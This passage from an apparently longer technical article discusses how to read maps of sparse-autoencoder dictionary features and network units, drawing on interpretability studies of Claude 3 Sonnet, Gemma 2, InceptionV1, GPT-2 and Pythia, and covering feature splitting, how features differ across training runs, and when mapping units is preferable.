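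Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on a middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They measured the closeness of features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Features for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz, were close to the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist regions in France and Scotland were further still. This order comes from the original distances, but the researchers chose the examples.

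Their accounts of clusters rely more on the pictures. They describe distinct groups around an immunology feature for weakened immunity, specific diseases and legal immunity. They also found regions with different themes around an inner conflict feature, but these were not cleanly separated. The boundaries in the immunology picture could partly come from the layout.

A model may know a concept that doesn't appear on these maps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Common concepts were much more likely to have a feature than rare ones. About 65% of that dictionary's features were dead, meaning they never activated over 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use.

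Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, give the clearest example of checking a t-SNE map in the original space. They studied 16,000 features from a layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and recorded which ones were active in the same blocks of 256 tokens. They grouped the features by these records alone, then coloured a t-SNE map of the features' directions by group. Features for code and mathematics were mostly on one side of the map and features for English text on the other.

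They then tested this impression in two ways. They regrouped the features by the cosine similarity of their directions and measured how closely the two groupings agreed. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's group from its direction. The results were 954 and 74 standard deviations better than those for shuffled groups or random directions. This is very strong evidence that features that are active together tend to have similar directions. It doesn't show that the layer has two or three separate regions, because the researchers chose the number of groups.

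Li and colleagues had less success with finer structure. They looked for parallelograms, in which the step from "man" to "woman" matches the step from "king" to "queen". Their first search among the dictionary features found mostly noise. The pattern became much clearer after they removed irrelevant directions, such as one for word length, but this was in the model's activations for single words, not in the dictionary features.

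### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Most published maps of dictionary features come from language models. For convolutional layers, some of the most relevant evidence is in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024), though it does not include a t-SNE or UMAP map. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's early layers and tested the resulting dictionary features on artificial curves with different orientations and radii. Some features closely matched known curve-detecting units, while others responded to orientations for which no unit had been found.

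This affects how to interpret gaps in maps of continuous families. If a ring of curve detectors has a gap at some orientation, t-SNE may have split the ring, or the layer may have no unit for that orientation. Gorton's results add a third possibility, that the layer represents the orientation across several units. A filter map can't distinguish the last two cases.

Gorton also examined a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. An autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. With a higher sparsity penalty, the combined feature became weaker and the other two became stronger, so the combined feature was probably a flaw in the autoencoder. How well an autoencoder separates meanings therefore depends on the sparsity penalty the researcher chooses.

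These results are examples, and Gorton doesn't claim to have tested systematically how common they are. For two of the layers, the autoencoders covered only one of several parallel branches. Later experiments showed that many features are spread across branches, so the autoencoders probably missed some. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues this work and lists displaying all the features at once as future work.

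### How the dictionary changes the map

A map of dictionary features depends on the dictionary as well as the layer, most obviously on the dictionary's size. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Because of this feature splitting, a clump can grow from one point to eleven without any change in the network. A clump on a feature map may therefore only reflect the dictionary's size, whereas one on a filter map can at least suggest that the layer has redundant units.

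*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested what larger dictionaries add by inserting their features into a smaller dictionary, one at a time, and measuring the reconstruction error. Some features reduced the error because they added information the smaller dictionary had missed, while others increased it because they duplicated information already there. In one pair of dictionaries for the language model GPT-2 Small, features tended to reduce the error if their closest match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity below 0.7, and to increase it if the similarity was higher.

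Larger dictionaries can also combine features instead of splitting them. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a small dictionary has six features for three colours and three shapes. A larger one has nine, such as "blue square" and "red circle". The nine are sparser because each coloured shape needs only one active feature instead of two. If the six original directions are at right angles, the two maps would look very different:

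| Pair of features | Dictionary | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and square | Six features | 0 |
| Blue square and blue circle | Nine features | 0.5 |
| Blue square and red square | Nine features | 0.5 |
| Blue square and red circle | Nine features | 0 |

The six features have no close neighbours, so any groups on their map would come from the algorithm. In the larger dictionary, each feature is equally close to two others of the same colour and two of the same shape. A flat map can't show all these distances correctly, and t-SNE may group the nine points by colour in one run and by shape in another. "Blue square" also has a similarity of 0.71 with the old features "blue" and "square", the same as unit A has with B and C, so a dictionary can bring back the problem it was meant to solve.

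This also happens in real dictionaries. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first and found that a feature for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, argue more generally that concepts and dictionary features match many-to-many. The feature that best fits a concept may be better described by a different concept, so labeling each point with a single concept can be misleading.

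The map also depends on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in those weights. They matched features across each pair and counted a match as shared if comparing the encoders and comparing the decoders both produced it, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. For a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, only 42% of 32,768 features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, 30% of about 131,000 were. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in no other run. Some of these were easy to interpret, so they weren't all noise.

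The overlap was higher for smaller dictionaries, longer training and autoencoders that use a ReLU with a sparsity penalty, as in Anthropic's studies. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work that found such autoencoders shared more than 90% of their features. A feature map from a single run could still contain many points that another run wouldn't reproduce. The solution is to train several dictionaries, put all their directions on one map and colour each point by the number of runs that found it.

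Curved families cause a different difficulty. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders tend to cover a continuous family with many narrow, partly redundant features. Suppose a layer represents the orientation of a curve as a position on a circle. Two coordinates can specify any orientation, but a dictionary might use 12 features spaced 30 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.87 between neighbours. A viewer could easily mistake the 12 points on the map for separate detectors or near-copies. The paper recommends analysing such features as a group.

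### Why researchers still map units

Dictionary features are often easier to interpret than individual units. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random units and found the features significantly more interpretable. Most of the features also didn't simply duplicate individual units. In a random sample of features, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any unit in any earlier layer.

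But units are fixed parts of the network, so everyone who studies the same layer of a trained network has the same 512 units. Mapping them doesn't require a second model with its own size, sparsity penalty and random start. A map of units also includes everything the layer computes, whereas a dictionary leaves some of it out. The reconstructions by Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

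Units are also the right objects for some questions. Someone who wants a smaller network has to remove units, because deleting a dictionary feature doesn't shrink the layer. The case for studying units is weaker where nothing in the network's design treats each coordinate separately. Templeton and colleagues studied the residual stream, the running total that a transformer passes from layer to layer, and point out that its individual coordinates have no special meaning to a first approximation. In a convolutional layer, however, the ReLU acts on each unit separately, so the units are more than an arbitrary choice of axes.

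A filter map could also combine the two approaches by marking units whose strongest images fall into clearly different groups and listing their nearest neighbours separately for each group. For unit A, the list would give B for cats and C for cars, which the position of a single point can't show.
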